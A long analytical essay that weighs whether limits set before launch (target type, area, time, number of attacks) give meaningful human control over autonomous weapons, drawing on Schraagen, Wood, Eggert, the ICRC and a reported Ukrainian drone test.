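Schraagen's answer to the definition fails because the definition says only that an agent "may" change its transition rules. The mistake is partly understandable, since Taddeo and Blanchard later describe their definition as referring to an agent with "some abilities for changing its transition rules", without the "may".

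His reply is more interesting as a prediction about weapons that do rewrite their rules. The prediction is plausible, but he cites no survey of commanders and no weapon that an army rejected for this reason. France drew a different conclusion in a 2016 paper that Taddeo and Blanchard quote. It thought programming a weapon for every situation in advance was unrealistic, so a lethal autonomous weapon would most likely have to learn, which would make it unpredictable. An army losing a war might accept some unpredictability if the alternative was a weapon that the enemy could easily fool.

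Schraagen accepts knowledge gained in controlled training as part of his relaxed version of self-governance, but he rules out a weapon that keeps learning in use without supervision. Developers can meet that condition by freezing the software after training and testing the frozen version, but somebody has to insist that they do.

### Does "bounded" rule anything out?

Schraagen often presents bounded autonomy as a fact about machines. He writes that "all current systems display bounded autonomy", and his central thesis is that absolute autonomy does not exist. Elsewhere he treats bounded autonomy as a standard that a system can fail to meet. He describes a commander approving a plan and passing it to a drone, and writes that "only then" do we have bounded autonomy, which implies that a drone sent out another way would lack it. He also says that people should not use a weapon that shows signs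 of setting its own goals.

If every weapon is bounded, being bounded cannot be a reason to accept one weapon and reject another. None of the writers discussed here makes this objection to Schraagen, but his own chapter contains an example that supports it. He says a dictator might program a weapon to kill many innocent civilians. People would have set that weapon's limits, and it might stay within them perfectly. Schraagen replies that such control is not "meaningful" in the sense that democracies give the word. That may be so, but the weapon is then ruled out for lacking meaningful control, even though it is bounded.

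Tighter bounds do not necessarily make a weapon more acceptable. An anti-personnel landmine stays where soldiers put it and responds to one trigger, yet most states have banned it by treaty. Taddeo and Blanchard class landmines as merely automatic, so Schraagen could leave them out of his account, but landmines still show that a weapon with very little freedom can be worse than one with more.

The analogy with Simon adds to the confusion, though Schraagen does not discuss the problem. Simon's bounds are incapacities, such as limited memory, that nobody imposes on people. Schraagen's general description of bounded autonomy also concerns incapacity, because it refers to how few environments a machine can cope with. His maxim, however, concerns constraints that people deliberately impose. Suppose a munition's developers trained it in a desert and its users send it to a snow-covered town. It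 has reached the limit of its capacity, but it may keep going and hit the wrong target. Its incapacity protects nobody unless someone has also instructed it to stay out of towns. Incapacities may also shrink as engineers improve the machines, but a restricted area stays restricted for as long as people enforce it.

The best defence of the concept is that Schraagen meant it to shift the debate from whether a weapon is autonomous to which constraints people have put on it, not to sort good weapons from bad. Simon's idea likewise doesn't separate wise people from foolish ones, but it led researchers to study how people actually make decisions. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) give Schraagen some support in *Stop Saying "AI"*, observing that the permissibility of using a military system can rarely be judged from the system alone, and that context and the limits on its use usually matter far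 more.

On that reading the concept is useful but modest, and it cannot support all the conclusions Schraagen draws from it. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, warns that political and strategic motives drive definitions of autonomy. His own definition has a political use too, because he concludes that supporters of meaningful human control who adopt it need not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. That conclusion follows only if the limits on a weapon are good enough, which the fact that every weapon has limits doesn't establish. The philosopher Linda Eggert, among others, doubts that control before activation can suffice.

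In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) propose a three-part standard for human control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must have done their work well enough for control to be effective. A munition with a fixed area, profile and flight time could still fail the second part if its users knew nothing about who lived in the area.

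### Premises that have aged

In his 2024 chapter, Schraagen supports his argument with some reassuring claims about the state of technology. He doubts that AI-enabled "killer robots" will ever materialise and compares them to self-driving cars, which had cost more than $100 billion since 2010 while Uber, Lyft, Volkswagen and Ford gave up their efforts. That comparison is weaker now that Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells driverless rides to the public in several American cities. Waymo's cars still fit his account of bounded autonomy, because the company decides which streets they may use, but self-driving cars are no longer an example of a technology that never arrives.

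He also says that Harpy, and possibly one Ukrainian drone, were probably the only weapons in operation that left people out of the loop. This was doubtful even at the time, because Scharre and Horowitz had already listed another in 2015. The PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service, releases a torpedo when a ship passes, and the torpedo then homes in on a nearby target. By 2026, Wood and colleagues had divided the weapons that militaries have or may soon have into those that find their own target after losing contact with an operator, those that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and swarms.

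The most important premise is that these weapons attack objects, not people. Schraagen uses it to argue that close-in guns carry minimal risk of wrongful harm. Scharre and Horowitz made a similar point about the supervised defensive systems that at least 30 countries had or were developing. The premise is reasonable for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but the same guns also fire at aircraft, including friendly ones, which usually carry people.

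Even in 2015 there was a possible exception on land. Scharre and Horowitz found conflicting reports about a South Korean sentry gun that targets people. Some sources said it could fire by itself under supervision, and others said a person had to authorise each shot. Schraagen mentions a dispute over whether drones in Libya attacked autonomously in 2020, and reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine. He also accepts that a munition might one day use face recognition to target a person, and replies that this too would depend on what people decide before activation. That is true, but setting limits for such a munition would be much harder than choosing speeds and angles for a ship's gun, because the limits would have to rule out attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

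## Whether limits set in advance amount to human control

Some critics would deny that anyone controlled a weapon after launch even if limits set in advance spared every civilian and every surrendering soldier. They want a person to control the attack as it happens. Defenders of advance limits reply that whoever chose the target profile, the area and the hours has already exercised that control. Both sides usually argue in terms of "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep more than nominal control over the use of force.

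### From "individual attacks" to "context-appropriate" control

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, while urging the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control "over individual attacks". Nathan Wood (2026), who recounts this history in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, complains that the group explained only briefly what such control involved. Opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons both adopted the phrase anyway, and researchers have since applied it to medicine and driverless cars.

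Much of the disagreement is over the phrase "individual attacks". Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". On a strict reading, that forbids every weapon that picks its target after launch, so Wood calls it a ban in disguise. It would also forbid many anti-missile systems that have to fire before anyone can react. He adds that "attack" in the law of war can mean a larger concerted effort, not just a single strike. If so, one decision by a commander could cover several strikes, but how many would still have to be settled.

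The UN's group of government experts on these weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks the group changed the wording because some states found the older phrase too political, but kept the underlying idea. In its 2025 draft, the group asks that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The new phrase does not by itself establish whether a person must be able to intervene after launch.

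Some writers settle by definition whether advance limits amount to human control. Eggert (2024), in *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, takes the phrase to mean direct, real-time control over life-and-death decisions. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, similarly require a person in or on the loop during the engagement. On these definitions, advance limits can never give meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can recall. But Eggert objects when Taddeo and Blanchard define autonomy as compatible with human control, because that definition assumes the conclusion. The same objection applies to defining control as requiring real-time intervention. It is more useful to ask what people want control to achieve, and whether advance limits achieve it.

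### Tracking and tracing

The best-known theory of meaningful human control comes from a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, people have "guidance control" over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. A driver who would stop if she saw a child in the road has guidance control over the car, but a driver having a seizure does not, because no reason would change what he does.

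Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to machines with two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. These can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one relevant person with a proper moral understanding of it.

A munition that dives at an enemy tank tracks a relevant reason if it would turn away should the crew surrender, but not if it would dive regardless. Tracing fails if the only engineer who knew that the munition confuses bulldozers with tanks has left the company and nobody told the commander. The paperwork might still show who approved the launch, but none of those people knew the munition could make that mistake.

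A person who approved every shot without understanding the system would satisfy neither condition. In principle, a machine could satisfy both without anyone watching it or holding an override button. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they thought such weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings.

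Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, uses the same ideas to reach a conclusion much more favorable to autonomy. He argues that "full" autonomy becomes unproblematic when control through engineering design is combined with control through military planning.

### The thermostat

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He sets the thermostat in his office to 72°F (about 22°C), and it adjusts the heating and air conditioning by itself. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat responds only to temperature, not to that reason. If control required tracking, Wood would not control the thermostat, though he plainly does.

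An ordinary thermostat is automatic and arguably not autonomous, so Wood also imagines a smart one. It senses how warm he feels, uses machine learning to improve its estimates, and adjusts the room to suit him. He can change its settings only early in the morning. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. In Wood's view, he still had meaningful control but failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

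Wood applies the same reasoning to weapons. International law does not require a weapon to respond to moral reasons, because people make the decisions. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, and is using that control criminally, even though they cannot control where each bullet lands. Wood adds that if control required certainty about a bullet's path, wind would undermine the shooter's control.

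The thermostat case shows that people control many devices that have no understanding of morality. It less clearly refutes the view of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who wanted a standard for life-and-death decisions. They could reply that the man who set the thermostat controlled the setting in the morning but not the temperature in the afternoon, when his colleague needed it to change.

If a person firing blindly has meaningful control in Wood's sense, as in the gun example, then a commander's having it is little evidence that an attack was acceptable. Wood partly accepts this, suggesting that meaningful control may be only a minimum condition for using a weapon. The smart thermostat in his example also seems to learn while in use, yet he rules out weapons that learn in the field because his argument depends on people having ultimate control over the program.

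### Control without supervision

Wood argues that people can narrow what an off-the-loop weapon might do until its behavior closely follows their intentions. Some of this narrowing comes from hardware. A weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

The rest comes from choosing where, when and against what to use it. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machine. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. They can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings it must not strike.

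Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He places meaningful control in the policy loop. Armies already rely on this kind of control when they plant anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery. A greater distance or a longer delay calls for more precautions, but he does not think it ever removes control by itself.

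Other writers also hold that humans exercise control mainly before launch. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a commander who authorises a system to engage certain kinds of target within defined parameters delegates execution but remains responsible. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a legal study, puts more emphasis on the stages before deployment and recommends designing systems to comply with the law from the start.

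For Wood, limits set in advance amount to human control only if the people who set them are competent. They must understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and know how to narrow the possible outcomes. Two crews could therefore enter identical settings and have different amounts of control. A crew that avoids farmland because it knows about the bulldozer problem has made a judgement about civilian risk, while a crew that has never heard of the problem may have avoided farmland by luck.

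### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided. If a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do so, every armoured vehicle it hits is a result of the commander's will.

If the weapon hits a bulldozer instead, Wood thinks the commander still had control, provided the commander understood the risk and took precautions. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier controls the grenade even if civilians turn out to be inside.

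A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand over the decision itself. Wood's main example is decision-support software that sorts through intelligence and recommends targets. A person approves every strike, but an analyst who trusts the software more than her own judgement may approve whatever it recommends. Wood compares such people to "meat-robots pressing buttons". The analyst also sees the recommendation before she has thought about the case, so it shapes everything she considers afterwards.

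On this view, a fire-and-forget munition can be under more human control than a system that waits for somebody to click "approve". This usefully corrects the habit of judging control by counting the people in the loop, but Wood overstates the contrast. He concedes that good design and training can keep people in control when they use decision-support software. Limits set in advance can also fail to secure human control, because an officer who simply accepts the limits that planning software proposes has handed over the decision before launching anything.

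Wood writes that users of autonomous weapons "must, in advance, consider the full context" of an attack. But the weapon will still launch if they neglect this duty. So how people chose a weapon's limits, as well as what kind of weapon it is, determines whether it extends someone's will.

### The assumption of good faith

Wood assumes that the states, companies and researchers involved are trying to obey the law. For states, this includes making a reasonable effort to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. He argues that if people acted in bad faith, no rules would matter and discussing control would be pointless.

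A commander can control a weapon without acting in good faith. If he wants to kill villagers and sends a suitable weapon to their village, he controls the attack. But control no longer implies acceptable use, because Wood relies on users to respond to a weapon's weaknesses with sensible precautions. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge an attack, since after a strike on a bulldozer, a careful commander and a callous one could cite the same area, hours and target profile.

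Much conduct also falls between good faith and bad faith. A supplier might test mostly on dry ground because it is cheaper, a staff officer might copy last week's area to meet a deadline, and a commander might assume that somebody else had checked for farms. None of them wants to break the law, but the resulting limits no longer reflect anyone's judgement about who is in the area. Filler warns that fear of falling behind rivals such as China could lead armed forces to field systems before they fully understand what those systems can't do. Rules are useful largely because people are sometimes careless or under pressure, so Wood is wrong to assume that no rule could matter without good faith.

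### What control is supposed to achieve

Eggert argues that human control does less than people assume to serve each of the three aims commonly given for it: keeping weapons within the rules, protecting human dignity, and making sure somebody is responsible for wrongful harm.

The usual worry about compliance is that a machine cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or judge how much civilian harm is excessive. Eggert replies that a moral problem would remain even if machines obeyed humanitarian law perfectly. The law allows an army fighting an unjust war to kill some civilians as a side effect of attacking a military target, and those killings may be morally wrong. She also thinks some lawful killings are defensible when human soldiers carry them out but not when machines do. People therefore have to decide which principles a weapon should follow before they can ask whether control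 makes it follow them.

She then raises what she calls an awkward tension. If a person must be able to intervene to make sure the weapon follows those principles, the weapon isn't really autonomous, and demanding meaningful human control amounts to demanding a ban.

Schraagen sees no contradiction between autonomy and human control, because people set the mission's constraints (mission autonomy) and the weapon acts by itself only within them (platform autonomy). He also cites Rebecca Crootof's warning that too strict a standard of control, such as requiring full awareness of the target area and the ability to abort quickly, would rule out whole classes of precision-guided weapons and might lead to more civilian deaths.

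This answers the charge of contradiction only if control before activation is good enough. It does not answer Eggert's point about law and morality, but that point also applies to rifles, so it is no special reason to reject limits set in advance.

### Programming at noon, attacking at two

Their sharpest exchange is about timing. In a note to her chapter, Eggert imagines people programming a weapon at time t1 to attack enemy combatants. At a later time, t2, the weapon selects particular people to attack, and it may be unclear why it attacked one and not another. She concludes that programming the weapon at t1 does not put it under human control at t2.

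Schraagen replies that such a weapon "would not have been tested properly", and that commanders would not trust or accept it. In his view, testing should have revealed any mismatch between the constraints and the weapon's behaviour. Similarly, he cannot see why Eggert would want control over Harpy after activation unless she distrusts its targeting criteria or how it was tested.

Whether Schraagen's reply works depends on what happens at t2. Suppose that at noon a commander sends an anti-tank weapon to an area of countryside, with permission to attack one tank during the next three hours. If it attacks a hay barn at two o'clock, something has gone wrong with the weapon, and better testing might well have revealed the problem. Schraagen's reply handles this kind of case best.

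Suppose the weapon finds three enemy tanks and attacks the middle one, for no reason that anybody can explain. It may be working perfectly, because the commander left that choice open. Testing might show which tank it tends to pick, but even a well-tested weapon still has to pick one. This may not matter much if all three tanks are equally legitimate targets. Eggert reports a similar argument by the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who says that people make the "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants and the machine only makes a "micro-choice" among them, much as a soldier might.

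But suppose the crew of the middle tank climbed out at half past one to surrender, and some villagers are now standing around it. The weapon attacks the tank. Its testers may even have tried this situation and recorded that it would attack. A commander can learn from testing how a weapon will respond to a given scene, but not which scene it will find at two o'clock. So "it was not tested properly" is a good answer to worries about malfunction but a poor one to worries about changed circumstances.

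Schraagen's own chapter weakens the reply further. He warns that test conditions may not represent the conditions of use, and writes that "surprise is continuous and ever-present". He also accepts Eggert's statement that human control before activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary.

Still, her conclusion is too sweeping. A gunner who fires a long-range shell also acts at t1, and someone could run into the target area before the shell lands at t2. Few people would say the gunner had no control over the attack. But the gunner chose a particular spot and the shell is in the air only briefly, whereas the commander of the anti-tank weapon chose a kind of object, to be attacked somewhere in an area at some point in three hours.

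A reasonable middle position is that limits set at t1 give control at t2 to the extent that what the commander knew about the people at risk is still true. That knowledge might stay accurate for hours over an empty stretch of sea, but it might be out of date within minutes in a town that families are fleeing. This position is less demanding than Eggert's standard, because it does not always require a person to watch. It is stricter than Wood's, because a commander could foresee every type of mistake the weapon might make and still know too little about who will be there.

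### Dignity and the freedom not to shoot

The most familiar form of the dignity objection is that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, so letting it choose whom to kill treats the victim as a mere object. Peter Asaro's version is that justice requires human judgement and nobody can delegate it to an automated process.

Shany and Shereshevsky see a difficulty with both versions. The people who programmed and deployed the weapon also made a decision, and they can understand the value of life. If the attack is lawful, it isn't obvious how their decision differs morally from a battlefield soldier's.

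They argue that the difference is the freedom not to kill. They grant, for the sake of argument, that an autonomous weapon might obey humanitarian law better than people do. But the law permits soldiers to use force against legitimate targets without requiring them to. Their main example is a story from George Orwell about the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him less like a fascist than like a fellow creature.

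An autonomous weapon with that soldier in its target profile would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore object that such weapons systematically apply force to the full extent the law allows. They value the possibility that a person might do something else at the last moment, for whatever reason. They do not rely only on compassion, since soldiers can also be angry or cruel.

Limits set in advance can meet part of this objection. People can program more restraint than the law demands, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone who is not holding a weapon. That rule would have saved Orwell's soldier. But rules can include only the kinds of mercy that someone anticipated, and much of what Shany and Shereshevsky value is unexpected. The people writing the rules also aren't facing a particular person they could decide to spare.

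The same is true of many ordinary weapons, however. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates cannot see the people it may hit. The crew can refuse to fire, just as the users of an autonomous weapon can refuse to launch it. The objection is therefore strongest where the machine replaces a person who would have seen the target.

Eggert doubts that human control protects dignity, because people are capable of extreme cruelty. She does not think this cruelty excuses violations of dignity by machines. If more precise weapons killed fewer people, respect for dignity might also count in their favour. She takes seriously the human ability to refuse. Her example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 went against military protocol and correctly judged a warning of an American missile launch to be a false alarm.

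Schraagen replies that meaningful control in a democracy involves many people, so no single malevolent person has all the power. He adds that ethics boards and consultation can involve more people still. This gives some protection against cruelty, but it does not help with last-minute mercy, because a committee that approved a target profile months ago cannot decide to spare a man when he is seen holding up his trousers.

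### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap created by machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own rules through experience, it may do something that neither of them could have predicted, and blaming them seems unfair.

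In 2007, Robert Sparrow considered who might be responsible for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could behave unpredictably. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires being able to hold somebody responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

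Advance limits help because they make more of the weapon's behaviour foreseeable. Freezing its software before use also prevents the learning that worried Matthias. Filler argues that any gap in responsibility results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology. He compares a commander to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. The navy still removes her, because responsibility comes with command.

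The best test of whether limits set in advance amount to human control is a case where a weapon obeys every limit and still kills the wrong people. Suppose a commander sends an anti-tank weapon to square D-14 between one and three in the morning, with permission to attack once. It destroys a bulldozer clearing rubble from a collapsed house and kills the driver and two rescuers. Who is responsible for the deaths depends on what the people involved knew.

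If the commander knew about the rescue work, or could easily have found out, the commander was negligent and there is no gap. If instead the commander made proper enquiries, had good reason to expect no civilian vehicles, and accepted a small remaining risk for an important military aim, Wood would still attribute the outcome to the commander. The commander foresaw this kind of mistake, so again there is no gap. But blame may be unfair if the risk was reasonable. The families are owed an explanation, which the commander can give, even if nobody deserves punishment.

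The difficult case is an error that nobody foresaw. Suppose the engineers had tested the weapon against many bulldozers and it had ignored them all, but echoes from the rubble made this one resemble a tank. The weapon stayed within its permitted area and hours and made only the one attack it was allowed, and the bulldozer matched its target profile as far as the sensors could tell. Filler holds that using a system that nobody can reliably understand in its setting is itself culpable. That is right if there were warning signs, but competent people can have good reason to think they understand a machine and still be wrong, as with a hidden fault in a car's brakes. The limits do not close this gap in responsibility, but they keep it small, because a weapon permitted one attack cannot repeat the mistake forty times.

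Eggert suggests that human control matters for responsibility mainly because it turns harm by a machine into a human failure to prevent that harm. If nobody can recall a weapon, that failure has to occur before launch, when somebody should have set a tighter limit. This account fits cases where a commander was negligent, but not cases where the harm resulted from an echo that nobody could have foreseen. Schraagen's reply that close-in guns attack only objects does not solve the problem, because an object such as a bulldozer can have a person driving it.

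Eggert's other suggestion, which is more helpful to the families, is to separate compensation from punishment, since only punishment requires someone to be morally to blame. States can owe reparations for an unjust war after the people who started it have died. Similarly, a state could owe compensation for the three deaths in D-14 even if everyone who set the weapon's limits had acted reasonably.

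## Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

The commander who sent an anti-tank weapon to square D-14 limited the type of target, the area, the hours and the number of attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants international law to require all four limits for every autonomous weapon. In a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it adds a fifth, that no civilians or civilian objects be present where the weapon operates. It also asks for human supervision wherever feasible, and for bans on weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people.

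Because users of autonomous weapons do not choose the particular target, the ICRC wants them to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. In its view, strict limits make that judgement possible by reducing the number of outcomes to consider.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), separates controls on the weapon, such as limits on its types of target, from controls on the environment where it is used. The distinction is useful because engineers can program a boundary or a timer into a weapon, but people usually have to keep civilians away themselves.

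### Types of target

A machine needs a limit on targets in the form of a target profile. The profile can be a set of preset measurements, such as speed or heat. A camera-guided drone may instead carry image-recognition software and a list of the categories of object it is allowed to attack.

The ICRC would permit only "military objectives by nature" as targets, such as tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets because of their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples include a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. If an army borrows a civilian vehicle to take soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. Its shape and heat stay much the same throughout, so a profile based on them cannot be used to tell when the vehicle is a lawful target.

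Restricting the profile to objects that are always military reduces the risk of hitting something whose status has changed. It also makes targets easier to recognize, since few civilian objects look like a submarine, for example. The ICRC warns that, by contrast, a weapon sent against utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

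A strict target profile can still fail when civilian objects resemble military ones. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if users launch a weapon against troop carriers where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Darkness, weather and enemy decoys can also change what the sensors register, so users need to understand how the sensors work as well as what the profile contains.

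### Area and duration

Users can set the area as a boundary on a map, which the weapon compares with its own position. They can limit the duration with a timer, or by choosing a weapon with only enough fuel for a short flight. Both limits reduce the number of civilians the weapon may encounter. A short duration also leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date.

The time an attack starts also matters, because a road that is empty at three in the morning may be full of children at half past eight. In *Target profiles* (2020), the campaign group Article 36 lists time separately from duration and location, and argues that users must control all three for the wider legal rules to work.

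An area limit can fail because the weapon miscalculates its position, for example when the enemy is jamming satellite signals. Even when the position is correct, a limit on where the weapon may attack does not protect people under its flight path, and the blast from a target near the boundary can extend beyond it. A time limit fails if the situation changes before the limit expires, as when a bus arrives five minutes into a two-hour mission.

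Time limits also raise the question of what happens to the explosives when the time is up. In 1907, states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines limited how long some mines could stay active, and required measures such as fencing and monitoring. For an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall, the ICRC wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it if the first mechanism fails.

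### Number of attacks

A software counter or the amount of ammunition on board can cap the number of attacks. The cap stops a weapon from repeating a mistake many times before anyone notices.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent for numerical limits. To be exempt from its ban, a weapon that scatters explosive submunitions must contain fewer than ten of them. Each must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

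A limit on the number of attacks by an autonomous weapon requires a definition of one attack. The ICRC counts one attack each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, even if it strikes that target several times. It acknowledges that others take different views. One possibility is to treat everything the weapon does after activation as a single attack, in which case a cap of one would restrict very little.

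Limiting the number of attacks each weapon can make doesn't limit the total for the operation. Forty drones allowed one attack each can make forty attacks, and if they run the same software, they may all make the same mistake. The number of attacks also doesn't determine the number of deaths, because a single hit on a fuel tank beside a block of flats could kill dozens of people. Commanders could also set a ceiling on expected civilian harm, but that is much harder to specify.

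### The absence of civilians

A limit to areas without civilians usually depends on what people know before launch, because a munition's sensors may not be able to detect whether a village is empty. People can also put up barriers to keep an area clear. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, or take measures to keep civilians out.

This limit reduces the harm from almost every other kind of failure. A weapon that leaves its area by a few metres or attacks an old tractor is less likely to kill a civilian when there are none nearby. The limit also makes proportionality much easier to judge, though damage to electricity or water supplies can still harm people a long way from the explosion. The ICRC says commanders must count such effects where they are reasonably foreseeable.

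The limit usually fails because the information is wrong or out of date. For example, families may be sheltering in cellars, or a farmer may come back to feed his animals.

The ICRC's rule would largely keep autonomous weapons out of cities, so an enemy could escape them by moving into a town. An army might also object to this, but it could still use other weapons there, subject to the ordinary law.

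### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an army sends a weapon to search for tanks in an area that also contains civilian vehicles. The expected number of wrong attacks on those vehicles is:

Expected wrong attacks = p(dA + rT)

Here p is the chance that the weapon mistakes any given civilian vehicle it detects for a tank. The area covers A square kilometres and starts with d civilian vehicles per square kilometre. Another r civilian vehicles arrive each hour, and the mission lasts T hours. So dA civilian vehicles are there at the start, and rT arrive during the mission.

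If p = 0.01, d = 0.5, A = 20, r = 5 and T = 2, the weapon detects ten vehicles that were there at the start and ten that arrive later. One percent of twenty is 0.2, so the army should expect an average of one wrong attack in every five missions.

But p is estimated from tests that may not have included the local farm machinery. If p is really 0.2, the expected number of wrong attacks is 4. The table shows how other limits change the result.

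| Limits | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected wrong attacks if p = 0.01 | Expected wrong attacks if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² for 2 hours | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 10 km² for 2 hours | 15 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 20 km² for 1 hour | 15 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 1 km² for 6 minutes | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Any area and time, with no civilian vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The table keeps r at 5 throughout. In reality, fewer vehicles would probably enter a smaller area, so shrinking it would help somewhat more than these figures suggest.)

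If p is twenty times higher than the testers estimated, the army has to shrink the mission to one square kilometre for six minutes to return to the risk it originally accepted. Keeping all civilian vehicles out reduces that risk to zero whatever p is, which is a good argument for the ICRC's fifth limit.

A cap of one attack instead limits the damage if the estimate of p turns out to be wrong. If errors are independent, meaning that mistaking one vehicle makes the weapon no more likely to mistake the next, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. This is about 18 percent if p is 0.01 and about 99 percent if p is 0.2. The cap makes hardly any difference at the lower error rate, but at the higher rate it reduces the average number of wrong attacks from four to about one.

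Errors are often not independent. If the weapon mistakes one bulldozer for a tank, it will probably do the same with the next bulldozer of that model. In the extreme case where all twenty vehicles are alike, the weapon attacks either none of them or all of them. With p = 0.01, the average is still 0.2 wrong attacks, but it now comes from a 1 percent chance of twenty wrong attacks. A cap helps much more in this case because it reduces those twenty wrong attacks to one.

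The formula assumes that the weapon detects every vehicle and, without a cap, has enough ammunition to attack them all. It counts attacks on vehicles, not deaths, so one wrong attack could hit an empty van or a full bus. It also leaves out villagers standing next to a real tank, who are at risk even if p is zero.

### Why an area is easier to check than "combatant"

Limits on area and time are easier to check than limits on targets. A commander, an opposing lawyer and a test engineer would normally agree on whether a weapon attacked inside square D-14 between one and three in the morning, because they can check with a map and a clock. They might disagree about whether the man it killed was a combatant, even if they all watched the same video.

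The ICRC explains that terms such as "combatant" and "military objective" require judgements about context and values that no formula fully captures. For example, a civilian stealing weapons from a military base would look the same on camera whatever his motive, but his motive determines whether the law protects him from attack. He keeps that protection if he wants to sell the weapons for his own profit, but loses it during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy.

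Surrender is just as hard to define by sensor readings. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may move much like one about to lift a rifle and shoot. Even a white flag has no agreed meaning. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a sign of a wish to negotiate.

Engineers can replace "combatant" with something measurable, such as "a person carrying an object shaped like a rifle". They can then test how often the software recognises that object, but the test would not measure how often the person carrying it was a shepherd, a police officer or a soldier trying to surrender.

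Checking whether a weapon stayed within its area or time limits can also be difficult. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out in an opinion piece, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), that when a drone flies behind enemy lines without a communications link, its users may be unable to verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. A crater still shows where the drone exploded, but may not show what it was aiming at.

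### The drone test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says that autonomous drones have already killed soldiers in a test with little more than an area limit. He described the test at a press event that New Scientist reported in 2026, and the Ukrainian news site Главком relayed his account in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. He said that two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, a unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode and searched a set area for things to attack.

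The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones that flew over afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

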